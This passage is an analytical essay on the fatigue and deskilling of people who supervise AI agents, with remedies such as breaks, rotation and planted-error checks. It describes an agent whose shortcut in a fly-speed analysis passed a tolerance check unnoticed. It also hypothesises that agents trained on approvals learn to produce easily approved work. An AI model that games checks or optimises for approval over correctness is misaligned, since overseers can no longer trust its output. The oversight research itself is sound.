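The study had eight tutors, no comparison group and only about three weeks on the new software, so it can't establish what caused the changes. It also didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught, and five conversations a week is a light load. But the study suggests that a lighter workload won't necessarily make supervision bearable, and an employer who looks only at workload scores would miss this.

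### More output than anyone can read

At Anthropic the load is much heavier. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. The researchers estimated how long it would take an employee to read everything their agents produced in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results:

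| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would therefore get through less than a tenth of the output. The estimate assumes 250 words a minute, which is probably too fast for code that the reader has to understand. But much of the output is intermediate work that nobody needs to read if the result is easy to check.

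Employees respond by doing more of what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring chains of them. Its share of agent sessions rose from 10% to 22% in six months, according to Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*. Hochstein reports that it was highest in infrastructure, at 29%. These figures don't measure how much time people spend managing agents, because a session can take a minute of someone's attention or an afternoon. Some meta-work saves attention, such as an agent that sorts other agents' requests. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial and urgent help in the same tone.

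According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), agents spent about 80% of interactive session time waiting for human input. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead describes the figure as 80% of session delays, which could be much less time. Neely points out that an agent left waiting overnight makes a sleeping employee look like a bottleneck. An idle agent costs little, and an employee who hurries back to it may review its work less carefully.

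Anthropic's engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents at about the same rate as code written by people, which is reassuring about the quality of the agents' code. But people reverse code only after they find something wrong with it, so this rate leaves out defects nobody has noticed. And an engineer who produces five times as much code at the same error rate also produces five times as many errors to find.

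### Does supervising wear away the skill it needs?

Fatigue passes with rest. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, published in August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a more lasting harm, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument extends Bainbridge's point about operators who lose their skills for lack of practice:

1. To judge an agent's work, a supervisor needs to know the subject, think critically and keep track of what the agent is doing.
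2. People keep these abilities by using them, and an agent takes over much of the work that would have exercised them. Beginners may never acquire them.
3. Supervisors then rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is right because it passes its tests.
4. If developers train agents on supervisors' approvals, the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve, which makes careful checking rarer still.

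The first step is well supported. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes an example from a computational biology laboratory. The scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

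Finding it required knowing how the laboratory does such analyses and why differences between flies matter. In another task, the lead researcher checked a graph of leg movements by looking for the alternation of left and right legs that he expected in a walking fly. Someone who had only ever supervised agents might not know what to look for in either case. Even his check could miss a mix-up between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one, which could shift every label by one video frame and leave the graph looking normal. These scientists were testing agents, so they had more reason to look closely than most users do. Passi also co-wrote the argument about skill loss, so the fieldwork is less independent support for it.

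The coding experiment with silent defects points the same way, since advanced programmers caught far more of them than beginners did.

Evidence for the second step is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite early research in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. That shows they were doing less of the thinking at the time. To show a loss of skill, researchers have to take the AI away and measure how well people do without it.

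Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland carried out without AI, before and after their clinics introduced a system that points out possible growths. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is consistent with doctors having come to depend on the system, but the study was observational, and differences between the patients or the doctors' workloads could explain some of it. The system was also a visual aid rather than an agent. In the coding experiment, people who often used AI agents caught about as many silent defects as people who rarely did, although 36 participants are too few to rule out a moderate loss of skill.

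The fourth step is a hypothesis. It depends on how companies use approvals in training, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test it.

An organisation can also lose skill by hiring too few junior staff, even if its current experts keep theirs. The share of junior staff among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to the Korean summary. Hochstein worries that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. This seems to me at least as serious as individual experts losing their skills, because an expert who is out of practice can recover much faster than a newcomer can learn the job.

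### Better tools, or a better job

Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is plausible, but some adaptation does occur. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often, which could be a sensible way to use limited attention.

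Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools will solve the problem. They recommend several such tools, but they argue that a supervisor needs the very abilities at risk to make use of an explanation, and that no display can fix a session that has gone on too long. The experiments on explanations support both sides. Explanations helped mainly when supervisors had independent information to compare them with, which a tool can supply but someone must still be able to interpret.

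Employers can also change the job. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Anthropic sells Claude, and the interviews provide evidence about business value but little about mental strain. In the BCG survey, brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support, and workers whose employers valued work-life balance had fatigue scores 28% lower. The tutors' experience suggests some simpler changes, such as agreeing on what counts as an error and telling supervisors what resulted from their feedback.

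### Breaks, rotation and limits on parallel work

The evidence is strongest for breaks, though it comes from older tasks. Mackworth's clock-watchers recovered fully after half an hour's rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who supervise AI agents take enforced breaks, share long tasks in shifts, and alternate between work with and without AI. They do not test any of these measures. Breaks can help only with problems caused by time on task, not with a supervisor's failure to understand the code.

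What people do during a break probably matters too. At Anthropic, Hochstein notes, a break from managing agents typically means going into a meeting.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed a 200-person technology company for eight months and found that AI tools increased people's workload and led to more burnout. Rogelberg reports that they advise keeping AI work to a set part of the day and pausing before a difficult decision. Confining AI work to one block should reduce switching between tasks, but it could also produce the long, unbroken sessions in which attention fades, so a three-hour block would need breaks.

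Rotation might preserve skill as well as attention, if people spend some of their time doing the work unaided. If a developer produces five times as much with agents as without them, one unaided day a week reduces the week's output by about 16% (21 units of work instead of 25). We don't know whether one day a week is enough to keep a skill, or more than enough.

The BCG researchers recommend a limit on how many agents a person uses at once. Such a limit is easy to enforce, but the survey doesn't establish what it should be, and the limit would count an agent that fills in forms the same as one that redesigns a database. It may be better to limit the amount of finished work waiting for review, so that nobody can start another agent until they have checked the last one's results. This would also deal with a problem that the software engineer Francesco Bonacci described to his followers in February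 2026: people accumulate half-finished projects that they can no longer make sense of. But people might approve work without reading it to clear the queue.

An employer could plant errors in agents' work in the morning and late in the afternoon to find out whether supervisors are tired or have lost skill. If they catch fewer in the afternoon, they need shorter sessions. If they catch few at either time, rest won't help much, and an occasional task without AI would show whether they can still do the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed planted errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Supervisors who expect their score to affect their pay will learn to spot planted errors rather than real ones.
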